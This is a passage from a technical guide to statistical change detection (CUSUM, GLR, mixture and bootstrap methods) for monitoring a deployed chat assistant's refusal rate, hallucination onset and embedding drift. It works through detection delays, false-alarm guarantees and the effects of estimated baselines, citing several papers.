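### A monitor tuned to the wrong refusal rate

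The table gives the average detection delay, measured in requests, for monitors that all have an ARL of 100,000. The figures apply when requests are independent and the baseline is known to be 2%.

| Refusal rate after the change | CUSUM tuned to 4% | CUSUM tuned to 3% | CUSUM tuned to the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9,100 | 5,900 | 5,300 |
| 3% | 2,300 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| 4% | 690 | 790 | 690 |
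| 8% | 170 | 230 | 140 |

For most of these changes, a wrong guess adds little delay. If the rate rises to 3%, the monitor tuned to 4% takes 5.5 hours to detect the change, about 50 minutes longer than one tuned to 3%.

The added delay is larger when the refusal rate rises to 2.5%. With increments of +0.693 and −0.0206, the average increment is zero at a refusal rate of 2.9%. Below that rate, W keeps drifting down even after the change. The monitor still raises an alarm after about 22 hours, compared with ten days in normal traffic, because extra refusals lift W off zero more often and make each climb more likely to reach the threshold. But these alarms depend on chance climbs, which become rare as the threshold rises. With the threshold set for an ARL of 100 days, the monitor takes about 27,000 requests to detect a rate of 2.5%, while one tuned to that rate takes about 9,200.

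A fall in refusals only makes this monitor quieter, so the operator needs the second statistic, for decreases, to detect one.

### What determines the delay

After a change, W has to climb to the threshold b, which is about ln(ARL)/ω, where ω is the tilt exponent. Dividing by the average climb per observation gives

delay ≈ ln(ARL) / (ω × mean post-change increment)

At a refusal rate of 3%, the mean increment of the monitor tuned to 4% is 0.0008 and ω is 1, so the formula gives a delay of 14,500 requests. For a monitor tuned to 3%, it gives 5,200. Both are far above the delays in the table because the formula is accurate only for very large ARLs. It is especially inaccurate when W climbs slowly, because random fluctuations then often carry W to the threshold early. Even with b = 11.5, the higher threshold from the simple bound, the delays are only about 6,500 and 4,800 requests.

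The formula does show what a wrong guess wastes. Multiplying any increment by ω turns it into a log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁/f₀), for a change from the baseline f₀ to some distribution f₁. If the distribution after the change is really g, the average of this ratio is

ω × mean post-change increment = D(g‖f₀) − D(g‖f₁)

where D(g‖f) is the KL divergence of g from f. The first term is the D in Lorden's bound, the most evidence an observation can supply. The second is the loss from expecting f₁ instead of g. A divergence is never negative, so no choice of increment can supply evidence faster than D, and only the correct log-likelihood ratio reaches it. At a refusal rate of 3%, each request could supply 0.0022 nats, but a monitor tuned to 4% loses 0.0014 of them.

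W therefore drifts upwards after a change only if the new distribution is closer in KL divergence to the expected post-change distribution than to the baseline. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) gives this condition for a version of CUSUM that also identifies which of several changes has occurred.

In *On Robustness of the Shiryaev–Roberts Change-Point Detection Procedure under Parameter Misspecification*, Du, Polunchenko and Sokolov (2015) computed how much longer detection takes when the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is tuned to the wrong shift in normally distributed scores. They tuned it to a shift of one standard deviation, with an ARL of 10,000 observations. When the real shift was half that size, the mean log-likelihood ratio was zero, so the formula predicts an infinite delay. The actual delay was 65 observations, compared with 45 for a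 correctly tuned procedure. When the real shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, the delay was 2,635 observations instead of 516.

Tuning the procedure for too small a shift also slows detection. When it was tuned for a shift of 0.1 and the real shift was 1, it took 37 observations instead of 14. When it was tuned for a middle value of 0.5, it was at most 20% slower than the best possible for every tabulated shift from 0.3 to 1. Du and colleagues also found that tuning errors matter more at higher ARLs, as they do for the refusal monitor.

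### Why the false alarm guarantee survives

A wrong guess about the change doesn't affect the guarantee that the ARL is at least e^b. The proof requires only that the likelihood ratio average 1 in normal traffic. That average depends on the baseline and the rate the operator chose, but not on the rate a future fault will produce.

Wu and Yang (2016) prove in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* that the false-alarm guarantee holds for both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts with any probability distribution in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, provided that the baseline in the denominator is correct. The detection delay is an average over data from after the change, so it does depend on how the data actually change.

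This division is convenient because an operator usually has plenty of normal data and very little from after a change. But an error in the baseline can break the guarantee.

### Tuning to the smallest change that matters

The simplest remedy is to decide which changes matter and tune CUSUM to the one that is hardest to tell from normal. If the team cares about any refusal rate of 3% or more, it tunes the monitor to 3%. The recursion stays the same:

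W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f_least(X_n)/f₀(X_n)))

Here f_least is the least favourable distribution, the member of the family of possible changes nearest to the baseline. Statisticians call this method robust CUSUM. It needs one addition per observation, like ordinary CUSUM.

*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) proves that a CUSUM designed for the least favourable change in a family is exactly optimal, in that no rule with the required ARL has a shorter Lorden delay for the worst change in the family. The main condition is that every other change in the family must tend to produce larger increments than the least favourable one. Refusal rates above 3% meet this condition because they produce more refusals, and each refusal raises W. If the baseline is also uncertain, the method uses the baseline distribution nearest to the changes, here the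 highest refusal rate that still counts as normal.

The table shows how much this protection delays the detection of larger changes. The monitor tuned to 3% takes 100 requests, or 14 minutes, longer than necessary to detect a rate of 4%. At 8% it takes about 65% longer than necessary, but this is again only about 14 minutes because large changes are quick to detect anyway. For most operators, saving hours on small changes is worth losing a few minutes on large ones.

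If the possible changes include both rises and falls, none of them is least favourable, because evidence for a rise is evidence against a fall. The team therefore needs one robust CUSUM for each direction. The method is also less useful if the team insists on catching very small changes, because it must then tune the monitor so close to the baseline that every larger change takes much longer to detect than necessary.

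When a score has no simple formula, the least favourable distribution may be unclear. The repository record of *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* summarises one solution, a distributionally robust CUSUM. This method starts from a small set of labelled examples of the change and considers all distributions compatible with them. The least favourable of these is a tilted version of the baseline, which a computer can find efficiently.

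*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) extends the idea to a monitor that can choose between several measurements but make only one at a time. The operator limits how often the monitor uses each measurement before a change. As false alarms become rarer, the procedure's worst-case delay approaches the shortest possible within these limits. A team might use this procedure to divide its checks between a score that takes little compute and a judge model that takes much more.

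### Considering many possible changes at once

Instead of choosing one change in advance, a monitor can estimate the size of the change from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) does for the size what CUSUM already does for the time, which is to take the value that fits best:

W_n = max over k of max over θ of Σ ln(f_θ(X_i)/f₀(X_i)), summed from i = k to n

Here k is a possible change time and θ is the unknown size, such as the new refusal rate. For the refusal marker, the best-fitting rate is the share of refusals since k. If 1,000 requests have arrived since then, 40 refusals give 7.9 nats of evidence for a change, 30 give 2.2 nats, and 10 give 3.1 nats. The same statistic therefore detects both increases and decreases.

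Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data breaks the simple bound on the ARL. If a single request is a refusal, the best-fitting rate is 100% and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. If it is not, the best-fitting rate is 0% and the ratio is 1/0.98. In normal traffic, the average ratio is then 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × (1/0.98) = 2 instead of 1. Two refusals in a row would add 7.8 nats and exceed the CUSUM threshold of 6.2, which happens about four times a day in normal traffic. The operator can reduce these false alarms by capping the rate at, say, 10%, but still has to find the threshold by simulation or a special approximation.

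The GLR also takes more computation. According to the survey by Xie and colleagues, it generally has no recursion unless θ can take only a finite number of values. The monitor therefore has to recompute the fit for every possible change time, and the number of these grows without limit. The usual solution is to consider only the last w observations as change times. This window must be at least as long as the expected delay, ln(ARL)/D, which is 1,450 requests for a rise to 4% and 5,200 for a rise to 3%.

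With a general score, each update takes about w² operations, or 27 million for a window of 5,200. At 10,000 requests a day, that adds up to only a few minutes of computing a day. The refusal marker needs only about 5,200 operations per request because running counts replace the sums. Computing time is a more serious obstacle for data that arrive thousands of times a second than for most chat traffic.

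As the ARL grows, the GLR's delay approaches that of a CUSUM tuned to the real change, whatever the size of that change. At moderate ARLs, the GLR can be slower than simpler rules. In simulations by Unnikrishnan and colleagues, robust CUSUM was faster than the GLR for some sizes of change.

A mixture avoids the trouble with the ARL by averaging over the possible changes instead of taking the best one:

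W_n = max over k of ln ∫ w(θ) Π (f_θ(X_i)/f₀(X_i)) dθ, with the product from i = k to n

The weights w(θ) add up to 1 and are larger for changes the operator takes more seriously. Each likelihood ratio averages 1 in normal traffic, so their weighted average does too. The ARL is again at least e^b, so the operator can set b = ln(target ARL) without simulation.

Spreading the weight over many possible rates loses some evidence. Suppose the team gives equal weight to all refusal rates between 0% and 10%, and the rate rises to 4%. With b = 11.5, the loss is roughly 1.6 nats, which takes about 200 more requests, or half an hour, to make up. This is added to a delay of 1,360 requests, but the monitor now covers falls as well as rises. Spreading the same weight over all rates from 0% to 100% would lose another 2.3 nats, mostly to cover rates that no plausible fault would produce.

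The mixture also has no recursion in general. But the operator can get nearly the same result by running a separate Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each of, say, ten refusal rates and comparing the average of the statistics with the target ARL. Each statistic keeps its one-line recursion. If the actual rate is one of the ten, the average is at least a tenth of the correctly tuned statistic, so the alarm needs at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats of extra evidence. For a rise to 4%, that takes about 290 more requests.

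### Estimating the change from recent data

Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, keep CUSUM's recursion and update the expected change as data arrive:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1}) + ln(f_θ̂(X_n)/f₀(X_n))

The estimate θ̂ comes from the w observations before X_n. For the assistant, it would be the refusal rate over the last few hundred requests. Because θ̂ doesn't use X_n, the likelihood ratio still averages 1 given the past, so the ARL is at least e^b. Some betting methods for detecting changes adapt to past data for the same reason.

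Noise in the estimate reduces the evidence from each observation. With one unknown quantity, the average increment after a change falls from D to about D − 1/(2w). A longer window reduces this loss but takes longer to fill with new data after a change. Xie and colleagues show that the best window grows with the square root of ln(ARL), so it is much shorter than the window the GLR needs. Each update takes about w operations instead of w².

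For a rise to 4% and an ARL of 100,000, their formula gives a window of about 300 requests, which contains only six refusals on average in normal traffic. The noise in so small a count reduces the evidence per request by about a fifth. The leading terms of their bound give a delay of 2,200 requests, compared with 1,450 from the corresponding formula for a CUSUM that knows the new rate. Scores that carry more evidence per observation than the refusal marker need much shorter windows.

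The best window depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know. A parallel version runs W copies with windows from 1 to W and raises an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. To keep the same guarantee, the threshold must rise by ln W. With 300 copies, the increase is 5.7 nats, which the refusal monitor would take about 720 requests to accumulate. With four copies, using windows of 75, 150, 300 and 600 requests, the increase would be 1.4 nats, which would take about 175 requests.

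In simulations with normally distributed scores, the parallel version with 15 windows detected the change nearly as fast as the single best window. For a shift of one standard deviation, the GLR was faster than window-limited CUSUM if its window was long enough, but a window of 10 observations made it much slower. For a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, window-limited CUSUM was faster than the GLR. At high ARLs, it was also faster than a CUSUM tuned to a minimum shift of 0.1, which is the robust method with a very cautious minimum.

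For the assistant's refusal rate, robust CUSUM looks like the best starting point because it detects large changes with only minutes of extra delay and its threshold is easy to compute. A mixture is a good option when the possible changes differ in direction or cover a wide range. Estimation makes more sense for scores with several unknown quantities, because the possible changes are hard to list in advance.

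### Learning the increment from examples

All these methods need a formula for the distribution of the score. An embedding or a list of token features has no such formula, but a classifier can learn the CUSUM increment if the operator has examples from before and after a change. The examples might come from an old incident or from a fault that engineers introduced on purpose.

The operator trains the classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. Let p̂ be its estimate of the probability that an observation comes from after the change, and let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of training examples from before and after. The increment is then

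ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) − ln(n₁/n₀)

With a perfect classifier, this equals the log-likelihood ratio. The second term corrects for unequal numbers of examples. Once the classifier is trained, each update takes one classifier run and one addition.

*Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation* (2019) compares CUSUM using exact increments with CUSUM using increments from neural networks trained on 500 or 2,500 examples of each kind. The larger training set gave better results, which the paper attributes to its having enough rare observations for the network to learn their likelihood ratios. Rare observations also affect the threshold, because large increments strongly influence ω. A learned ratio need not average exactly 1 in normal traffic, so the operator should set the threshold using normal data held out from training.

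A learned increment is still tuned to the changes in its training data. A classifier trained on one software fault may give little evidence of a different one.

### Detecting the onset of hallucination

Igor Itkin tested learned increments on text from language models in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. He used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which human annotators marked the made-up passages. Of the 2,700 test responses, 943 contain at least one such passage. The detectors read 33 features of each token, including the log probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and had to raise an alarm once a made-up passage began. Itkin set every threshold to give an ARL of about 100 tokens.

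At that ARL, the paper's divergence estimate of 3.5 nats per token gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5 = 1.3 tokens. A different estimate, which doesn't assume normal distributions, gives 2.8 nats per token and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens. The table shows how far the detectors were from these minimum delays.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
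| CUSUM with Gaussian increments | 41 tokens | not reported |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent neural network, output compared with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent neural network, output added up by CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network reads tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, so its output already accumulates evidence. Itkin interprets it as a learned CUSUM. Its average detection delay was 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the 24% to 30% of onsets that it caught. The average rises to 56 to 66 tokens if each miss is counted as a delay lasting to the end of the response. The paper describes every detector as catching under a third of onsets, although its results give 40% for the boosted trees.

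The delays in the middle column are hard to compare because each detector caught a different set of onsets. The recurrent CUSUM was faster than the boosted trees, but it caught far fewer onsets, and these may have been the easy ones. Some catches may also be luck, since a rule with an ARL of 100 tokens will often give a false alarm somewhere in the rest of a response.

Most of the improvement seems to come from better increments. Replacing the linear classifier with boosted trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding up the trees' output with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The recurrent network's further gain of 1.9 tokens was within the noise.

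Itkin uses the delay formula to explain the remaining gap between 11.5 tokens and 1.3. The learned increments have a tilt exponent of 0.95 and average 0.82 after an onset, so they provide 0.78 nats of evidence per token, less than a quarter of the 3.5 nats in the features. This raises the predicted delay to ln(100)/0.78 = 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two is there because the formula assumes independence, while neighbouring increments are strongly correlated.

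Recalibrating the network's confidence can't recover the lost evidence, because halving every increment doubles ω and leaves their product the same. Reshaping the output more flexibly raised the evidence only from 0.78 to 0.87 nats per token. Itkin also added a feature that measures how much the model's repeated answers contradict one another. It contained an estimated 0.83 nats of new information but did not improve the network's detection delay.

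Much of the lost evidence seems to lie in the spread of the features, which changes more than their averages after an onset. Shifts in the averages account for only about 0.4 of the 3.5 nats. A CUSUM whose increments respond to changes in spread and correlation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best single-token classifier, though only on text from open-weight models.

Lorden's lower bound of 1.3 tokens may also be the wrong standard for this task, because it assumes that a change is permanent. Made-up passages in RAGTruth last only about 11 tokens on average, so a detector that needs 11.5 tokens will often raise its alarm after the passage has ended, when evidence is no longer accumulating.

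## What happens when the baseline is estimated

The guarantee that the ARL is at least e^b holds only if the increments use the right baseline. In the examples so far, the assistant's normal refusal rate was exactly 2%. In practice the team has to estimate the rate by counting refusals in a calibration set, a stretch of traffic it assumes is normal, and the count depends partly on chance. If the assistant refused 40 of 2,000 requests, the estimate is 2% with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 2.3%.

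### How a small error shortens the average run length

If the true rate is 2.3%, the tilt exponent ω drops from 1 to about 0.63 for the monitor tuned to a rise from 2% to 4%. The ARL grows like e^(ωb), so at b = 11.5, the threshold from the simple bound, the smaller exponent alone would cut the ARL by a factor of e^(0.37 × 11.5), or about 70. The constant in front of the exponential roughly doubles, so the ARL falls only about thirtyfold, from 20 million requests to 640,000. That is still 64 days, well above the ten days the team asked for, because the simple bound sets the threshold so high.

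A team that calculated its threshold exactly has no such margin. With the threshold of 312 steps, the Markov chain equations give an ARL of about 20,000 requests at a refusal rate of 2.3%, compared with 101,000 at 2%, so false alarms come every two days instead of every ten. The ARL falls about fivefold rather than thirtyfold because ω multiplies a lower threshold. For the same reason, longer ARLs shrink by a larger factor. A monitor set for one false alarm a year would give one every 20 days at 2.3%.

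The table shows how the size of the calibration set affects a monitor with an exact threshold and a ten-day target. It assumes independent requests and an estimate of 2%.

| Calibration requests | Standard error (points) | ARL if the true rate is one standard error higher | ARL if it is two standard errors higher | Chance that the ARL is under five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 1.9 days | 14 hours | 35% |
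| 10,000 | 0.14 | 4.5 days | 2.2 days | 20% |
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 6.9 days | 4.9 days | 3% |
| 200,000 | 0.03 | 8.3 days | 6.9 days | under 0.1% |

For a ten-day ARL, a baseline estimated from 50,000 requests, or five days of traffic, seems enough for most teams. It leaves a 3% chance that the actual ARL is less than half the target. A one-year ARL needs about 170,000 requests for the same chance. Dependence between requests would raise both request counts.

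Continuous scores have the same problem. Suppose the team estimates the judge model's mean grade from 400 grades, which gives a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. An error of that size in the wrong direction reduces the effective slack from 0.25 to 0.20. With h = 19.1, Siegmund's formula then gives a one-sided ARL of about 41,000 grades instead of 200,000.

In quality control, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulates calibration with 25, 50 and 100 small groups of measurements and recommends at least 100 when the false alarm target must be met. That advice is for short production runs, and 100 groups would be too few for a monitor that must run for 100,000 observations without a false alarm. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) builds on a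 proof that a CUSUM-type test can use an estimated baseline and still be asymptotically optimal, but an asymptotic result doesn't give the number of requests an operator should collect.

One response is to design for a range of baselines. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reverses the usual problem by fixing the detection delay and looking for the longest possible ARL at every acceptable baseline. If the operator cares only about the shortest of these ARLs, robust CUSUM is the best rule. To lengthen the ARL at the other baselines too, Mei's rule raises an alarm only when the evidence against each baseline in the range passes that baseline's own threshold. For the family of distributions he studies, which includes yes-no markers, checking the two ends of the range is enough. This approach suits cases where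 a policy sets the acceptable range, such as a legal limit on a contaminant in drinking water.

### Which average run length should a user want?

The ARL of a monitor with an estimated baseline can mean two things. The conditional ARL averages the run length over future traffic, given the calibration set the team drew. The unconditional ARL also averages over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

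The average time between false alarms across many teams can be very different from the time any one team sees. Suppose many teams each estimate a 2% refusal rate and use the same threshold, but the true rate is 1.7% for half of them and 2.3% for the other half. The first half get a false alarm every 79 days on average, and the second half every two days. The average across all teams is about 41 days, which is four times the target and far from what either group sees.

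An engineer who corrected that average would lower the threshold until the average fell to ten days, and the unlucky half would get even more false alarms. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found this effect in a CUSUM for normally distributed data with an estimated mean. They conclude that the standard correction for the unconditional ARL moves the threshold in the wrong direction. They consider the conditional ARL more relevant because users normally estimate the baseline once and keep it, even after an alarm, and sometimes run several charts on the same estimate.

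Monitoring for longer doesn't reduce the error from estimating the baseline. For a chart that judges each observation separately, *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves that once the calibration data are fixed, the run length follows a geometric distribution whose mean is determined by the estimated parameters. A team with an unlucky calibration set therefore gets too many false alarms for as long as it keeps that set.

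Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend the unconditional ARL for users who collect fresh calibration data after every alarm. These users get only one run from each calibration set, so their average over many runs is the unconditional ARL. Lombard and Hawkins compare this with the ordinary t-test, whose 5% error rate is an average over both samples. Holding one sample's mean fixed would change the error rate, but nobody considers that a defect of the test.

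The argument is sound for the procedure described, and the disagreement is mostly about what users do in practice. A team that calibrates the refusal monitor in January and restarts it with the same 2% baseline after each alarm should use the conditional ARL. Even a team that recalibrates every time may use only a few calibration sets a year, too few to rely on an ARL averaged over many such sets.

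### A bootstrap that protects the conditional average run length

Gandy and Kvaløy raise the threshold just enough that the conditional ARL meets its target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Because the size of the error in the baseline is unknown, they estimate it with a bootstrap, which treats the calibration set as the true distribution, draws new calibration sets from it, and measures how far their baselines fall from the original. For the assistant, with 40 refusals in 2,000 requests and a target ARL of 100,000 requests, the method works as follows.

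1. Estimate the baseline from the calibration set and find the threshold that would be right if the estimate were exact. Here the baseline is 2% and the threshold is 6.2.
2. Draw 2,000 requests from the calibration set at random, putting each one back before the next draw. One such sample might contain 34 refusals, an estimate of 1.7%.
3. Set up a monitor from this new estimate, tuned to a rise from 1.7% to 3.4%, and calculate two thresholds for it. If the true rate were 1.7%, the monitor would need a threshold of 6.1. But the samples come from data with a rate of 2%, and at that rate it needs 9.0. The shortfall is 2.9.
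4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and find the shortfall that only 10% of the samples exceed. This is about 4.9, which corresponds to a sample with 32 refusals.
5. Add that shortfall to the original threshold, which gives about 11.

The higher threshold increases the delay in detecting the doubled refusal rate from 690 requests to about 1,300, or just over three hours. This threshold is close to the 11.5 from the simple bound, so a team that used the bound already had roughly this protection by luck. With 50,000 calibration requests, the adjustment shrinks to about 0.6 and delays detection by only ten minutes.

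Gandy and Kvaløy recommend working with the logarithm of the threshold, which makes the coverage more accurate when the calibration set is small. They simulated normally distributed data with a target ARL of 100 observations. Without the adjustment, about half of the monitors reached the target, and with 50 calibration observations more than a fifth had an ARL below 50. With the adjustment, about 90% reached the target and detection was only slightly slower.

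The new samples can come from the calibration data or from a distribution fitted to the data. When the data were exponential but the fitted distribution was normal, sampling from the fitted distribution missed its target, while resampling the data worked well with 500 observations. However, resampling can't produce a value more extreme than any in the calibration set. A Shewhart chart reacts to single extreme values, so Gandy and Kvaløy prefer a fitted distribution for that chart.

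### Thresholds without an assumed distribution

The bootstrap can also replace the assumption of a normal distribution when the threshold is first set. *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits* (Chatterjee and Qiu, 2009) uses a series of thresholds instead of one. The threshold at any time depends on the sprint length, which is the number of observations since the CUSUM statistic was last at zero. For each sprint length, the statistic has a simple distribution that depends only on the baseline and the slack.

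Their algorithm first smooths the calibration data into a continuous distribution. It then draws scores from this distribution, runs CUSUM on them, and records the statistic's value each time the sprint length reaches a given number. A high percentile of these values becomes the provisional threshold for that sprint length. A single threshold covers all sprints longer than some maximum, and results were fairly stable when this maximum was between 20 and 50. Finally, the algorithm simulates complete runs and scales all the thresholds together until the average run length matches the target.

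This method removes the error from assuming the wrong distribution shape, but not the error from an unlucky calibration set. It would help little with the refusal marker, since a yes-no score has only one possible shape, and is more useful for response times or embedding distances. Lombard and Hawkins point out that thresholds of this kind need a substantial calibration set, and that the operator must recompute them whenever the normal level shifts permanently.

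### Charts that update the baseline as they run

A self-starting chart needs almost no calibration data because it keeps improving its estimate of the baseline. Douglas Hawkins introduced the version for normally distributed scores in 1987. It compares each new score with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones:

(X_n − mean of X_1, …, X_{n−1}) / (standard deviation of X_1, …, X_{n−1})

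Early in the run, this ratio varies more than a normal variable because the estimates are poor. But its exact distribution is a scaled Student's t, so the chart can convert each ratio to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability. The converted values are independent and exactly normal, so CUSUM can use the ordinary threshold for a known baseline after as few as three observations. The unconditional ARL is then exactly right if the chart collects new starting data after each alarm.

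Lombard and Hawkins write that a fully satisfactory chart of this type exists only for the normal distribution. For yes-no markers, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) avoids estimating the baseline by using Fisher's exact test. Suppose the assistant has refused 30 of its first 1,000 requests. If the true refusal rate hasn't changed, those refusals are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, so the number among the first 600 requests has a known distribution that doesn't depend on that rate. The method applies Fisher's test at every possible change time and compares the strongest result with a threshold.

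Ross and colleagues found the thresholds by simulating a million streams with a rate of 50%, so at other rates the method raises false alarms less often than intended. With a target ARL of 500 observations, the actual ARL was about 630 at a rate of 5% and about 1,000 at 1%. In their simulations, detection was comparable to that of a CUSUM given the true rates before and after the change. Finding thresholds for an ARL of 100,000 would require simulating streams much longer than the 2,000 observations they used.

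Updating the baseline can hide a change that comes early or slowly. If the assistant's refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4% after 1,000 requests, the running average reaches 3% after another 1,000, which halves the difference between the baseline and the new rate. The average hardly moves before CUSUM raises the alarm if the rate doubles after 100,000 requests instead.

A monitor can miss a slow change even when it has plenty of data. Suppose the team recalculates the baseline every day from the previous week, and the refusal rate rises by 0.02 points a day, from 2% to 4% in 100 days. The baseline is never more than about 0.08 points behind the current rate, so the monitor gives an alarm about once a week instead of every ten days, a difference nobody would notice. With the baseline fixed at 2%, it would give an alarm about once a day by the 25th day, when the rate is 2.5%.

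*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) measures how much a growing reference set slows detection. Kuang and Xia monitored an image classifier's uncertainty after the images became corrupted. With 20 clean images for calibration, a method that added each new image to its reference set took 176 images to reach an 80% chance of detection, while their own method, which kept the 20 images fixed, took 28. With 50 clean images, the figures were 40 and 20. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the growing reference set may not explain the whole gap.

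For the assistant, a fixed baseline from a large calibration set is safer, with a person deciding when to replace it. A self-starting chart makes more sense in the first hours after a new model is deployed, when there is no normal traffic to calibrate on.

### Comparing embeddings with a reference set

An embedding may contain hundreds of numbers, and nobody can write down the distribution of normal prompts in such a space. The usual solution is to keep a reference set of normal prompts and measure how far the latest prompts are from it. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function that gives two embeddings a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart:

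MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the two groups come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average. If users start asking about something new, recent prompts resemble one another more than they resemble the reference set, and the MMD rises.

The threshold for a sliding-window detector is hard to set, partly because the windows overlap. If each window of 25 prompts has probability q of exceeding the threshold in normal traffic, the ARL can range from about 1/(2q) to 25/q, depending on how strongly the exceedances cluster. *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026) uses this one-window probability to bound the ARL for a given calibration sample. It describes the nominal false alarm level as only "roughly controlling" how often false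 alarms occur.

Reusing one reference set also makes successive results dependent, even when the prompts are independent and there are no windows. Suppose a monitor reduces each prompt to one score and ranks it among 50 reference scores. The first new score has a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of exceeding them all. If five of the first 100 new scores have done so, the highest reference score was probably too low, and the next new score has a 6 in 151 chance, about 4%. Kuang and Xia prove the general rule. With n reference scores, the probability that the t-th new score falls in a particular gap between them is

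(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

A calibration method that treats the ranks as independent repeatedly counts the same sampling error in the reference set as new evidence of a change.

A third mistake is to simulate normal traffic by drawing windows from the reference set. Every prompt in a simulated window then has an exact copy in the reference set, with a similarity of 1. This makes the simulated distances too small, so the threshold is too low and false alarms are too common.

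Cobb and colleagues' varying thresholds already deal with the overlap between windows, and their remedy for the estimated baseline is to hold out some normal data. For a window of 25 and 1,000 normal observations, each simulation randomly picks 951 as the reference set and treats the other 49 as a short stream, just long enough for 25 overlapping windows. No observation is in both the reference set and the stream. The deployed detector also uses a randomly chosen reference set of 951.

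In tests on artificial data, the method's average run lengths (ARLs) were within about 1% of the target, while two earlier methods missed it by 19% to 25% on average. Another test used tissue scans from several hospitals, with 20,000 reference scans and a target ARL of 5,000. The actual ARL was 4,949 scans, and the detector raised an alarm after an average of 53 scans from a new hospital. These figures are averages over many setups, so they don't directly show how much the ARL varied between reference sets. But the pooled run lengths closely followed a single geometric distribution, which would be unlikely if the variation had been large.

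### What a fixed calibration set can never reveal

Kuang and Xia prove that, for monitors that limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, a guarantee that holds for every calibration set and every possible distribution of normal scores is useless. If the limit is 5%, a monitor with this guarantee has at most a 5% chance of detecting any change. This is because any calibration set could, by bad luck, have come from the distribution that the traffic now follows. An alarm would then be false, so the monitor must keep the chance of raising one to at most 5%.

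Guarantees therefore have to allow for some bad calibration sets, as the 90% in Gandy and Kvaløy's method does. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) does this without assuming a distribution, by putting a band around the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration scores, there is a 95% probability that, for all values at once, the share of scores below a value is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share. The monitor subtracts the width of this band from the evidence so that an error in the baseline can't accumulate into an alarm. If the true distribution lies within the band, the false alarm limit holds for the calibration set used.

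The deduction slows detection a lot when calibration data are scarce. With 20 scores, the same band extends 30 points on each side. In the experiment with corrupted images, an earlier method that also uses a band didn't reach an 80% chance of detection within 5,000 images when it had 20 clean images. With 50 clean images, it reached that chance after 94 images.

More monitoring can't always make up for a small calibration set, even under the weaker guarantee that averages over calibration sets. Kuang and Xia show that if a normally distributed score shifts by μ standard deviations, no monitor that works for all distributions and limits the lifetime false alarm probability to 5% can have a detection probability above

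Φ(√n × μ − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of calibration scores. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and 400 calibration scores, the limit is 64%, even if the monitor runs forever. Endless traffic reveals the new distribution exactly, but only the calibration set shows what was normal before. With 2,000 calibration scores, the limit rises to 99.8%.

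## What dependence and daily cycles do to the threshold

The thresholds so far are based on the assumptions that requests have independent outcomes and that normal traffic at 3 a.m. resembles normal traffic at noon. Xie argues that statisticians should instead treat a language model's interactions as a dependent process. Many standard methods require exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. That is hard to defend when users write each prompt after reading the last answer. Xie therefore looks for a change in the distribution of the score given everything that came before it. The article is a short discussion without data, but measurements of production traffic support much of it.

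### How real traffic departs from independence

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models on one commercial platform. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of their previous request, and about 80% came within 10 seconds. Nobody can type a request in 0.1 seconds, so much of this traffic must come from software. The chat assistant receives a request every 8.6 seconds on average. If its users behaved the same way, most repeats would come immediately after the same user's previous request in the sequence, or close to it.

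In *ServeGen*, a study of Alibaba's model-serving platform, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people's multi-turn conversations with one reasoning model averaged 3.5 turns, typically about 100 seconds apart. At the assistant's request rate, a dozen requests from other users would arrive between one turn and the next, so an operator who checks only neighbouring requests for correlation would miss the link between turns of the same conversation.

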